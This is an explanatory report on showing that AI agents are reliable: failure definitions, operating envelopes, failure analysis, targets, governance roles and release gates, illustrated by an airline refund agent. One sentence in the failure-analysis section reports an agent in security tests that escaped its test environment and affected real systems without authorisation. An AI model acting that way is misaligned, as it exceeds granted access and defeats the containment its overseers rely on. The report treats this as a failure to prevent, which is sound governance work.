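# Showing that an AI system is reliable under varied conditions: claims, governance, evidence, monitoring and standards

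## What it means to show that an AI system is reliable

In engineering, reliability is the degree to which a system performs its intended function over a stated period under stated conditions. Engineers have long made and checked reliability claims about aircraft, reactors and cars. Organisations now make them about artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including agents, which produce text and also take actions such as sending messages or moving money. To show that an AI system is reliable, an organisation has to state exactly what it claims and produce evidence that others can check.

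A dispute over an airline fare is an example of what goes wrong otherwise. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its reply also linked to a page that said the airline did not give the bereavement rate after travel. Moffatt bought tickets, applied within a week, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that its reply had included the link.

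British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

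The decision has limited legal weight because, as Business Law Today notes, it does not come from a court. The tribunal decided only who was responsible for one failure. Air Canada gave it no information about the nature of the chatbot, which may have been a language model or a fixed script. Working out how unreliable the chatbot was would require knowing how many bereavement questions it answered and how many it got wrong, and the decision includes neither number. An airline wanting to prove that it had taken care would also have needed records of what it had checked.

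### Reliability, capability, accuracy, robustness and safety

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a set period and in set conditions, a definition it takes from an international standards document. Reliability differs from capability, which is what a system can do, even if it doesn't do it every time. An agent that once sorted out a difficult refund across three airlines has shown capability, but it hasn't shown that it can process a thousand ordinary refunds without failure.

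Average accuracy is closer to a measure of reliability, but it doesn't show how failures are distributed. Two agents could each succeed 80% of the time across ten kinds of task, with one always succeeding at eight kinds and always failing at the other two, and the other failing one attempt in five on every kind. Only the first agent's owner would know which tasks to give to staff instead. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of outcome consistency, from 0 to 1, on which the first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. A high score doesn't imply success, because an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1. The paper also reports that, across the 15 models tested, reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

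Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to the research, that a 1% error rate is not acceptable if the errors are completely unpredictable. For agents working alone where the stakes are high, they think reliability stops being an issue only somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. They offer this range as a judgement, without deriving it. The right figure presumably depends on how much harm a failure does and whether anybody can undo it.

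Robustness is the degree to which performance holds when inputs, tools or surroundings change. NIST also applies the term to unanticipated uses, whereas a reliability claim covers only its stated conditions. Safety concerns whether a system causes harm. An agent that refuses every refund is useless, even though it endangers nobody's life or health. An agent can also perform a badly designed function with perfect reliability and cause harm each time.

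The field has no settled definition of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as a broad property with four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the system's confidence matches its results) and safety (how bad the failures are). They took these from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. A document on the website of the Bureau of Indian Standards uses the term more narrowly, so that a reliability assessment estimates failure-free operation in a specific context and does not determine whether outputs are correct, safe or robust.

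The narrow usage is helpful because it keeps the terms distinct, and it excludes less than it seems to. If an airline's definition of failure includes paying the wrong person, its reliability claim covers the rate of wrong payments. If its stated conditions include badly spelled requests, the claim also covers robustness to bad spelling. Even Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, because an average would hide a rare catastrophe.

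### What a claim needs

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) states that a reliability claim is not valid without a clear definition of failure, a precise operational envelope and documented evidence.

The failure definition is a written rule for deciding whether an outcome or action counts as a failure, and how severe it is. Pan and colleagues want it to cover unacceptable processes as well as wrong results, including breaches of policy, unauthorised actions, privacy violations and unsafe use of tools. On this view, an agent fails if it pays the right refund after opening a stranger's booking, but succeeds if it passes the case to a person because it lacks the information to decide. They also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. This is harder to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model may produce its written reasoning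 after reaching its answer.

The operational envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and surroundings for which the organisation makes the claim. The standard example of failure outside the envelope is the Ariane 5 rocket. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a US expert committee, describes how engineers reused guidance software that had been dependable on the Ariane 4. The assumptions about its surroundings no longer held on the Ariane 5, and the system failed catastrophically.

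Documented evidence means test results from before release, and monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. It remains valid only while the conditions it was based on stay materially the same. The Council put the burden of proof on the developer and regarded software as "guilty until proven innocent".

Take an invented airline whose AI agent reads refund requests, decides them and pays. The airline announces that the agent handles refunds reliably.

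- Without a failure definition, the airline can count only the occasions when the agent crashed. A passenger wrongly refused, or paid on somebody else's card, does not appear in the figures.
- Without an envelope, nobody knows whether the claim covers a ticket from a travel agent if the airline tested only tickets that it had sold itself. Every awkward case becomes an exception after the event.
- Without evidence, a precise definition and a careful envelope add up to a well-written promise.

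The Council asked for most of this in 2007: explicit claims, stated assumptions about the environment, and evidence. It also asked for the level of dependability, preferably as a number. The triangle does not list this level as a separate part, but it should, because almost no test result could disprove a claim that a system "fails rarely".

### Why AI makes this harder than ordinary software

It was already difficult to show that ordinary software is reliable. An engineer who tests a physical part at a few loads can infer much about how it behaves at the loads in between, because physical behaviour tends to change smoothly. The Council observed that software lacks this continuity, so limited testing rarely gives compelling evidence of how it will behave under all conditions. It proposed adding analysis, which means reasoning about the program itself, sometimes including mathematical proof.

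Much of that remedy is unavailable for large AI models. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a possible future standard, describes formal verification of large models as "not generally achievable". The evidence therefore has to come mainly from observing the system as it runs, which is difficult with AI systems.

A conventional refund program normally gives the same answer to the same request, but a language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so an agent built on one may approve a request and later refuse an identical one. A single passed test is therefore weak evidence of reliability. Testers have to repeat the task and report how often the system succeeds, and readers of the report have to accept a likelihood, even if they wanted a definite yes.

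Customers can make a wider range of requests in a text box than in a form with drop-down menus. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". The agent's surroundings vary too. A database may return its columns in a different order, or a booking service may time out. NIST's outline describes a combinatorial explosion of situations that an organisation might want to evaluate with finite time and money. Any set of tests covers only a sample of these situations, so how far its results apply to real use depends on how closely the sample resembles that use.

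Suppliers add a difficulty that the airline cannot fix with more testing. Most organisations using AI depend on long supply chains, and according to the outline, knowledge is split along them. A model's developer understands the model but may not know how an airline uses it, while the airline knows its passengers and fare rules but lacks the developer's technical insight. If the supplier replaces the model behind the refund agent, the airline's earlier test results describe a system it no longer uses. Smaller changes can also make earlier results out of date. Pan and colleagues recommend that an organisation document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects.

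A system can also fail when every component appears to work. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Testing the model alone would miss this failure, so a claim of reliability has to cover the whole working system, including the people in it.

### Who is involved, and some vocabulary

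The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the EU AI Act's definitions of "provider" and "deployer". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. One organisation can be both. For example, an airline that builds a refund agent on a rented model and runs it under its own name is the agent's provider and deployer, while the supplier remains the model's provider.

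An assessor checks a system or an organisation against stated requirements, and may work for the organisation or for an outside body. A regulator is a public authority with legal powers over the product or the sector. The tribunal in Moffatt's case decided one customer's claim after the loss, so it was neither an assessor nor a regulator.

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it meets the needs of its intended use. If Air Canada's chatbot ran on a script that contained the 90-day sentence, it would have passed verification but failed validation. Verification and validation are both part of what NIST calls TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation). According to NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, the purpose of TEVV is to provide evidence that systems can meet people's goals while minimising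 negative impacts.

Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, and also the work of producing and checking the evidence for it. A standard is a published set of agreed requirements, definitions or methods, which organisations generally follow by choice. In certification, an outside body confirms in writing that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. Law binds everyone it covers, whether or not they have adopted any standard.

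### Evidence about the organisation and evidence about the system

Some of the evidence for a reliability claim concerns the organisation, including who approves a release, how staff report failures and what the records contain. The rest is the system's measured behaviour in tests and in service. People often offer organisational evidence when asked about the system, perhaps because it is easier to collect.

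The National Research Council's report explains why evidence of a good process cannot replace evidence about the system itself. On a production line, inspectors judge the process by sampling its products, and if the process is good, they can trust the products they did not sample, because the line makes large numbers of identical items. Software teams rarely make the same thing twice, and the Council warns that "even an organization with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software". It called claims of extraordinary dependability that rest on process alone "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible". The report predates today's AI, but a refund agent with a new model and a new prompt is also a new product, so last year's good procedures do not show that it is reliable.

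The same caution applies to certificates for organisations. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, on the international standard for managing AI, explains that what is assessed is the management system. The certification body DQS says that customers and regulators increasingly rely on the certificate as evidence of responsible AI governance. It may well be good evidence of that, but an airline could hold the certificate and still run an agent that misreads fare rules.

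Measuring behaviour is not enough by itself either. A test result applies only to the version tested, and only the organisation's records can establish that passengers are dealing with that version. The Council made this point about software generally, and it matters more when a supplier can change the model. Someone also has to act on the results. A monthly count of wrongly refused refunds helps passengers only if someone has the job of reading it and the authority to stop the agent.

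The Council also thought that process matters to quality, although good practices can improve a system without proving how good it is. It attributed the excellent record of aircraft software largely to the industry's safety culture, and suspected that much of the benefit of DO-178B, the industry's software standard, came from the culture it encouraged.

Air Canada's emails contain some organisational evidence. The representative who admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading also told Moffatt that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. So the airline had some way of correcting mistakes, at least after a customer had pursued one for months, but the email doesn't show how many other passengers had received the same advice. For the refund agent, the link between tests and records may be as simple as a version number. The test report would list the model,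 prompt and tools it covered, and a release record would confirm that the same versions are paying refunds today.

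## Writing a reliability claim that can be tested

The invented airline's announcement that its agent handles refunds reliably gives a tester nothing to measure. The airline can make the claim testable in six steps. The order matters because later steps depend on earlier decisions.

1. State the intended function. The agent reads a refund request, checks who is asking, decides whether the fare rules allow a refund, and pays it.
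2. Define failures and sort them by severity. A serious failure is a wrong payment or a payment without an identity check.
3. Draw the operational envelope. The airline lists the tickets, requests, tools and data formats for which it makes the claim.
4. Choose the unit of exposure. The airline counts failures per refund request.
5. Set a target rate and a confidence level. The target is at most 1 serious failure in 1,000 requests, at 95% confidence, in each of four conditions: ordinary requests, reworded requests, tool faults and changed data formats.
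6. Say when the claim expires. It lapses when the airline or a supplier changes the model, prompt, tools or fare rules, and in any case on a date written into the claim.

The airline and these numbers are invented. The agent handles 2,000 refund requests a day, so a failure rate at the target means about two serious failures a day, or 730 a year. An airline that couldn't tolerate that many should set a stricter target before it starts testing.

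The 95% describes the test, not the agent's success rate. The airline has to design the test so that an agent with a true failure rate above 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5% chance of passing. Such a test needs thousands of requests in each condition, even if the agent makes no serious mistake.

### Defining and counting failures

A failure definition works if two people reading the same log would agree on whether the system failed. "Wrong payment" therefore needs to be defined, here as a payment that goes to the wrong person, is for the wrong amount, or is a refund that the fare rules don't allow.

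Writing such rules is harder than it looks. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service that includes 50 airline tasks. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of these, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so the team removed them. The agents' accuracy was significantly higher on the remaining 26 tasks than on the full set, which suggests that faults in the test caused many of the apparent failures. Even on the remaining tasks, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation, which is a good reason for the airline to make wrong payments the main part of its definition.

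The definition also covers some payments that harm nobody. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. They count this as a violation even though the caller is the real customer, because somebody who guessed a reference could get through the same way.

Severity classes separate trivial failures from grave ones. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) uses four, from catastrophic (such as death or a significant loss of assets) to minor (no long-term harm and negligible loss). Most wrong refunds would fall near the bottom of that scale, so the airline needs classes that suit its business.

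The airline should also count wrong refusals, as a less serious failure. Otherwise an agent could meet the target by refusing everybody. The agent could also meet the target by passing every case to staff, since Pan and colleagues treat a justified handover as a success. A second, looser target for wrong refusals and needless handovers would rule out both.

A count of failures means little without the amount of use it covers. Pan and colleagues analysed records of self-driving cars on California's public roads from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo's cars dropped out of autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Waymo's cars had driven much further. Zoox's rate was 0.593 per 1,000 miles, about seven times Waymo's rate of 0.083.

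The choice of unit can also make a system look more reliable than it is. If the agent makes ten tool calls per request, one serious failure in 1,000 requests becomes one in 10,000 tool calls. The airline counts requests because a passenger experiences the request as a whole. It also needs a rule for passengers who send the same request three times, since counting all three would make the failure rate look lower.

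### Drawing the operational envelope

Makers of automated vehicles already have a well-developed way to specify the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive, including the types of road, the weather and the time of day. They call this set of conditions the vehicle's operational design domain. ASAM, an association that develops standards for automotive testing, gives the example of a motorway system whose domain might cover only four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions.

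ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD, a machine-readable format for these domains, separates the design domain from the real world in which the vehicle drives. The two usually differ, and no list of attributes can cover everything a vehicle might meet. ASAM therefore asks for sharp boundaries, with every listed attribute either inside or outside the domain. The writer also has to decide whether anything the list omits is inside or outside. Under restrictive wording, anything the list does not allow is outside, which is the safer default for an agent that pays out money.

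Khlaaf extends the idea from cars to AI systems in general. Khlaaf's proposed attributes include the application, the people involved, the data and interfaces through which harm can arise, the assets at stake, and protected characteristics such as language and disability. These characteristics matter to the airline because a passenger writing in a second language may phrase a request in a way that no tester tried.

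An agent's envelope should also cover what the agent has permission to do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can navigate a crowded hospital corridor but may not enter it at certain hours. In its scheme, acting outside the domain voids every guarantee that depends on that domain, however capable the robot is. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that needs a supervisor for refunds above $500.

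The airline's envelope could look like this:

| Attribute | Inside | Outside | What the agent does outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Sold by the airline itself | Sold by a travel agent | Hands over to staff |
| Request | A refund request, however worded | Anything else, such as a claim for lost luggage | Refuses and directs the passenger to the right page |
| Authority | A refund within the agent's payment limit | A refund above the limit | Hands over to staff |
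| Tools | Working normally, or with listed faults such as time-outs | No record of whether a payment went through | Stops and alerts staff |
| Data | Known formats and listed changes, such as reordered columns | A missing or unreadable fare | Stops and alerts staff |

The last column matters as much as the others. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* asks developers to show that a vehicle drives safely within its conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, which it can do by handing control to a human driver or by reaching a "minimum risk condition". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, also has separate requirements for driving at the boundary and for reaching that condition.

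When the refund agent can't tell whether money has already left the account, the safest response is to stop, because trying again might pay the passenger twice. The airline should also count a refund on a travel agent's ticket as a failure, even if the amount is right, because the refund agent did not detect that it had left the envelope.

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition of reliability transfers directly to AI agents. An agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed pattern of demand from which to calculate a failure rate. This objection is strong for a general-purpose assistant. Khlaaf proposes assessing one application at a time, as aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design for particular requirements. The refund agent has one job and a short list of tools, so the airline can write down most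 of its operating conditions. The airline can't predict everything that passengers will type, so the claim will be weakest for unexpected messages.

### Looking for failures before they happen

An airline that defines failures from past complaints will miss those that haven't happened yet. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an established engineering method for finding possible failures by working through a system part by part.

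The team lists the system's parts and what each should do. For each part, it records the possible ways of failing, called failure modes, along with each mode's causes, its effects and the signs that would reveal it. It then ranks the risks by severity and likelihood. Khlaaf's template uses a number for severity and a letter for frequency, so "2B" marks a critical and probable hazard. Finally, the team adds controls to prevent or limit each failure and scores the risk again, repeating until the remaining risk is acceptable.

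Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI by looking for failures at four levels:

- Component failures occur in the model, its data or the surrounding software. The model misreads a fare rule, for example, or the booking service goes down.
- Operational-loop failures occur when each output looks plausible but the agent's cycle of checking, acting and stopping goes wrong. It may pick the wrong tool, retry without limit or hand over too late.
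- Agent-conduct failures are actions that break the agent's rules on matters such as authorisation, privacy or honesty. Opening a stranger's booking is one.
- Network or governance failures arise from the way several agents work together or from weak oversight. One agent's summary may leave out a fact that the next agent needs.

A single incident can involve all four. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity tests in which an agent found a network route out of its test environment, continued past the intended limits and affected real systems without authorisation. Oversight of the testing was also weak.

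Three rows of the airline's analysis might read as follows. All three failures are serious under its definition.

| Failure mode | Level | Cause | Effect | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent applies an old fare rule | Component | Search returns a superseded document | Passenger receives the wrong amount | Amount differs from a separate calculation | Ordinary software checks the amount against current rules before payment |
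| Agent pays twice | Operational loop | Payment service times out and the agent tries again | Passenger receives a second payment | Two payment calls for one request | Payment service rejects a repeated request number |
| Agent pays without an identity check | Agent conduct | Agent accepts a booking reference as proof of identity | Money may go to a stranger | No identity check in the log before payment | Payment service refuses to pay until it has a record of the check |

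Each of these controls sits outside the model. Pan and colleagues recommend keeping permissions in particular outside it, so that the agent cannot waive its own limits.

The fourth level would matter if the airline added a second agent to check the first one's payments. If each agent missed one error in 100 and they failed independently, both would miss only one error in 10,000. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so a second agent might approve mistakes it should catch.

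Khlaaf argues that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) does not suit AI systems. Engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic, because they come from the design and recur whenever the same circumstances do. FMEA also examines individual parts, so it can miss failures that emerge only from the whole system. Khlaaf prefers methods that examine the whole system and start from the conditions in which it could cause harm.

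The levels above the component answer part of this criticism, because they direct the team's attention to sequences of actions, permissions and oversight. They don't solve the problem of estimating how likely AI failures are. Khlaaf acknowledges that this problem is open and also affects the proposed alternative. Before testing, the airline's likelihood scores would be little more than guesses. The airline can use them to decide what to test and what to block, but not to support the claim of 1 in 1,000.

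### Choosing the target

A real airline would have to justify its target, starting with the harm a failure does. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues report, because such a failure can kill everyone on board. A wrong refund loses the airline money and trust, so a much higher failure rate may be tolerable.

A simple measure of risk multiplies the probability of a failure by its average severity. By this measure, an agent that overpays by $10 once in 100 requests is as risky as one that sends $10,000 to a stranger once in 100,000, because each loses an average of 10 cents per request. But the airline could budget for the small overpayments, while a single $10,000 loss might cause a scandal. Pan and colleagues warn that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. This is a reason to set a separate target for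 each severity class.

The acceptable rate of wrong decisions also depends on whether they can be reversed. The airline can easily top up a refund that was too small, but it may never recover money paid to a stranger. Holding each payment for a day would give staff time to cancel some of the wrong ones. The airline could then accept a higher rate of wrong decisions, because fewer would become losses.

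Another approach is to compare the system with people who do the same job. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted rules requiring automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. The airline could apply the same failure definition to a sample of refunds handled by staff and require the agent to do at least as well.

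Comparing the agent's failure rate with the staff's can be misleading. If staff handle the difficult cases and the agent gets the simple ones, equal failure rates would mean the agent is worse. People also tend to make scattered mistakes, whereas an agent that misapplies a fare rule may repeat the error across hundreds of requests before anyone notices. Matching the human rate is therefore a sensible minimum, but the airline still has to decide how much harm to accept.

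Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. They attribute the wide adoption of coding assistants, despite imperfect reliability, to the fact that a person reviews each output before it takes effect and can catch mistakes. An agent acting alone has no such check. In their example, an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. At the airline, such an agent would mishandle 200 requests a day.

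With good reviewers, an agent and its reviewers together can meet an error rate that the agent alone would miss. Suppose the agent proposes a wrong payment in one request out of 100, and staff catch nine of every ten wrong payments. Only one wrong payment in 1,000 requests then goes through, a tenth of the agent's own rate.

But staff who have approved hundreds of correct refunds in a row may stop looking closely. Some of the same researchers put the argument to NIST in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which concedes that collaboration between people and agents is "woefully under-theorized and under-measured". The airline would have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, perhaps by slipping known mistakes into their queue.

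A passenger whose refund goes to a stranger loses the same amount whether or not an employee approved it. The reliability target for the whole system should therefore depend on the harm and stay the same at every level of autonomy. The more autonomy the agent has, the more of that target it has to meet by itself.

### Common errors

One common error is to define the envelope to match the test set. An airline might test its agent on a month of tidy requests from its website and then claim reliability for "standard online requests". The evidence would support that claim, but passengers would still send other kinds of request. BSI (2023), the British standards body, makes the related point that the area where a company deploys a vehicle system may have conditions outside the system's design domain. The envelope should be defined first and the tests derived from it. The first requirement for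 test cases in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) is that they cover all the essential scenarios in the original design.

Narrowing an envelope after poor results can still be legitimate. The University of York's guidance recommends further restrictions if developers can't show that a vehicle is safe enough within its original conditions. But the restriction has to change what the system does. If the refund agent fails on tickets with several passengers, the airline can exclude them from the claim, provided that the agent now recognises those tickets and hands them over. If the airline only rewrites the claim, the agent will keep making the same mistakes.

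Another error is to define failures after seeing the results. Suppose the test log contains four payments without identity checks, all to the right passengers. The team will be tempted to call them harmless and remove them from the count. Defining the event in advance, as Pan and colleagues recommend, prevents this. The airline could date its failure definition and try it on some old cases before testing starts. If the definition later proves faulty, the team should correct it and rescore every result, including those that had counted as successes.

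Averages can hide a weak condition. Suppose the agent's true rate of serious failure is 0.2 per 1,000 in three of the four conditions but 3 per 1,000 during tool faults. The plain average is 0.9 per 1,000, which meets the target, even though the agent fails at three times the permitted rate during tool faults. Weighting the average by real traffic hides the problem further, because if tool faults affect only one request in 100, the average falls to about 0.23 per 1,000. On a day when problems with the payment service cause a tool fault on every request, the airline can expect six serious failures among its 2,000 requests.

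## Assigning responsibility for the claim

A reliability claim needs people who can defend it, withdraw it and stop the system when the claim no longer holds. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes a case where nobody had these jobs. Staff in a major aerospace company's legal department had built an AI agent, which began to handle sensitive work. When somebody asked how the department would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would receive the alert, nobody could answer. The agent's creators knew their own field well but had no training in reliability engineering.

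Unclear responsibility has been a problem with older systems too. After an outage on an Australian share-trading platform, an IBM review found that responsibility for the upgrade project was unclear, according to a summary on Central Banking's *Systemic risk* page.

### Six roles and their records

The invented airline could divide the work among six roles. A small company may have to combine some of them, but whoever builds the agent shouldn't also decide whether it has passed its tests.

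| Role | Decides | May refuse | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable executive | Whether a version goes into service, and how much risk to accept | Any release | Signed decision naming the version |
| System owner | What the claim, envelope and failure definition say | Any change to the agent | Dated versions of the claim, and a change log |
| Building team | How the agent works | To submit a version it doesn't trust | Version history and its own test results |
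| Validation team | How to test, and whether the results meet the target | A release with inadequate evidence | Test plan dated before the tests, and a report on every version, including those that failed |
| Operator | When to pause the agent | To keep the agent running | Log of real stops and practice stops |
| Internal audit | What to examine | Nothing, but it reports directly to the board | Findings, management's replies and the dates of repairs |

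The accountable executive can delegate tasks but still has to answer for them. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, applies this principle to the boards of the financial firms it supervises. Under its *Supervisory expectations for the management body* (2025), a board that hands a responsibility to a committee remains accountable for it.

The operator has to be able to stop the agent without asking anyone. If the agent's 2,000 daily requests arrive evenly, it handles another 500 during a six-hour wait for a manager's permission. The airline should also accept some false alarms, because an operator who gets into trouble for one will hesitate the next time.

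The validation team needs to be independent in more than name. *Qualitative Standards*, a chapter of banking rules on the UK's legislation website, includes two tests of independence that an outsider can check. The function that manages operational risk must be independent of the units it reviews, and its budget must come from the head of risk management or a supervisory board member, not from a business unit. If the manager of the refund agent sets the validation team's budget, the team fails the second test.

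Internal audit has no veto because auditors who approved releases would later have to examine their own decisions. Auditors' usefulness depends heavily on the information they can access. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish four kinds: structural (such as policies and organisation charts), procedural, operational and technical. At the airline, an auditor who had only the policies could confirm that a release procedure exists, but would need the system's logs to find out whether anyone had bypassed it.

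### The three lines model

Many organisations arrange such roles using the three lines model, also called the three lines of defence. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, explains the version that the Institute of Internal Auditors published in 2020. The first line provides the product or service and manages its risks. The second line supports the first with expertise, monitors it and challenges it. Both are part of management. The third line is internal audit, which is accountable to the board and gives it independent assurance.

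At the airline, the accountable executive, system owner, building team and operator would form the first line, and the validation team would be in the second. The executive runs the business that saves money by using the agent, so the validation team should report to someone else, such as a chief risk officer.

The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said their organisation followed it. In 2022, Schuett found no public evidence that the big technology companies or the medium-sized AI laboratories had adopted it, although the big companies seemed to have internal auditors.

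*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the model "transfers intact" to AI agents, with one addition. Organisations should list the underlying model, prompt templates, tool definitions and document collections as separate items, keep them under version control and have them independently reviewed, because several agents may share them. If the airline's refund, rebooking and baggage agents all run on the same model, one change by the supplier affects all three, and each of the three system owners may assume that another has checked it.

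### Measure 8.1 of the EU code

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI models, which developers can build into many different products, divides duties in a similar way. The Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may use other ways to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The chapter therefore places no duty on the airline, but the airline can still borrow its structure.

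Measure 8.1 concerns systemic risks, such as major accidents or loss of control over a model. It names four responsibilities and describes who might hold each:

- Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risks. A committee of the supervisory board or another independent body holds it.
- Ownership means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents. It belongs to the executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as research and product development, and they assign parts of it to managers below them.
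- Support and monitoring means helping the risk owners and checking their work. At least one executive holds it, for example a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- Assurance means reporting to the supervisory board or independent body on whether the company's processes are adequate. A head of internal audit might hold it, with help from outside assessors where appropriate.

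Ownership, support and assurance correspond to the three lines, and the board is responsible for oversight. Small and medium-sized companies get a lighter version, which still requires an executive who supports and monitors but does not repeat the ban on that person also running research or products.

Under the Code, a company that follows this allocation is presumed to have fulfilled the Measure. This is weaker than a presumption of legal compliance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that under the AI Act only harmonised standards, which are European standards cited in the EU's Official Journal, create that stronger presumption.

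Measure 8.2 requires boards to check whether the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture, and its suggested indicators include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

In October 2026 the Commission's digital policy department, DG CNECT, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the Code's measures on responsibility for risk. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. It interprets the wording in light of the surrounding law and the Measure's purpose, and compares the result with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It then gives priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. Two principles of EU law also guide the interpretation. Proportionality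 means that a duty should not go further than its purpose requires, and *effet utile* means reading a rule so that it has a practical effect. On that approach, appointing a chief risk officer with no staff and no access to test results would be hard to defend.

The airline could turn the text of the measures into questions of its own, each with a document as the answer:

- Which board committee oversees the agent, and when did its minutes last mention it?
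- Which executive owns the risk, and which managers hold the parts below?
- Does the executive who monitors the risk have any responsibility for the agent's savings or launch dates?
- Who tells the board whether the process works, and has that person seen the logs?
- What did the validation team ask for last year, and what did it get?

### A release gate for the refund agent

A release gate is a checkpoint where named people must approve each version of a system before it can proceed. Suppose the supplier offers a new model and the team building the refund agent wants to switch the agent to it.

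The building team submits one fixed combination of model, prompt and tools, with a list of changes and its own test results. The system owner submits the reliability claim and an updated analysis of possible failures. The validation team submits results for each of the four conditions in the claim, from tests it ran on that exact combination. The operator submits the record of a practice stop, including what happened to payments already under way.

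The system owner, the validation team and the operator can each refuse a release, but only the accountable executive can approve one. Missing evidence should block a release just as bad evidence does. For example, in Levy and Berger's scheme, an agent with no valid owner is not ready for use until someone takes it over. Internal audit stays out of the decision and later checks a sample of releases. The airline can also enforce release decisions in software by having the payment service reject any agent version that isn't on the approved list.

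Suppose the new version meets the target for ordinary requests, reworded requests and changed data formats, but the validation team estimates 3 serious failures per 1,000 requests during tool faults and refuses to approve it. The supplier is about to withdraw the old model, so the accountable executive asks for an exception, which is permission to run the system for a limited time with a stated requirement unmet. If the executive could grant the exception alone, the validation team's veto would be only advisory. The airline therefore also requires the chief risk officer to sign, and sends every exception to the board committee.

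| Entry | What the airline records |
|---|---|
| Unmet requirement | At most 1 serious failure in 1,000 requests during tool faults |
| Evidence | Validation team's estimate of 3 in 1,000 |
| Reason | Supplier withdraws the old model in three weeks |
| Objection | Validation team's refusal, attached in full |
| Limit on use | 200 requests a day, with the old version handling the other 1,800 |
| Extra control | Staff approve every payment during a tool fault |
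| Approved by | Accountable executive and chief risk officer |
| Lapses | After 14 days, at the first serious failure, or when anyone changes the agent |

Over 14 days the new version would handle 2,800 requests. Even if every request met a tool fault and staff caught no mistakes, the estimate implies about eight serious failures, and the exception would end as soon as anyone noticed one. The software should then send all requests back to the old version without waiting for a meeting. Renewal should require new evidence, because renewing the exception every fortnight without it would in effect lower the target. Until the new version passes, the airline can't apply its claim to that version during tool faults.

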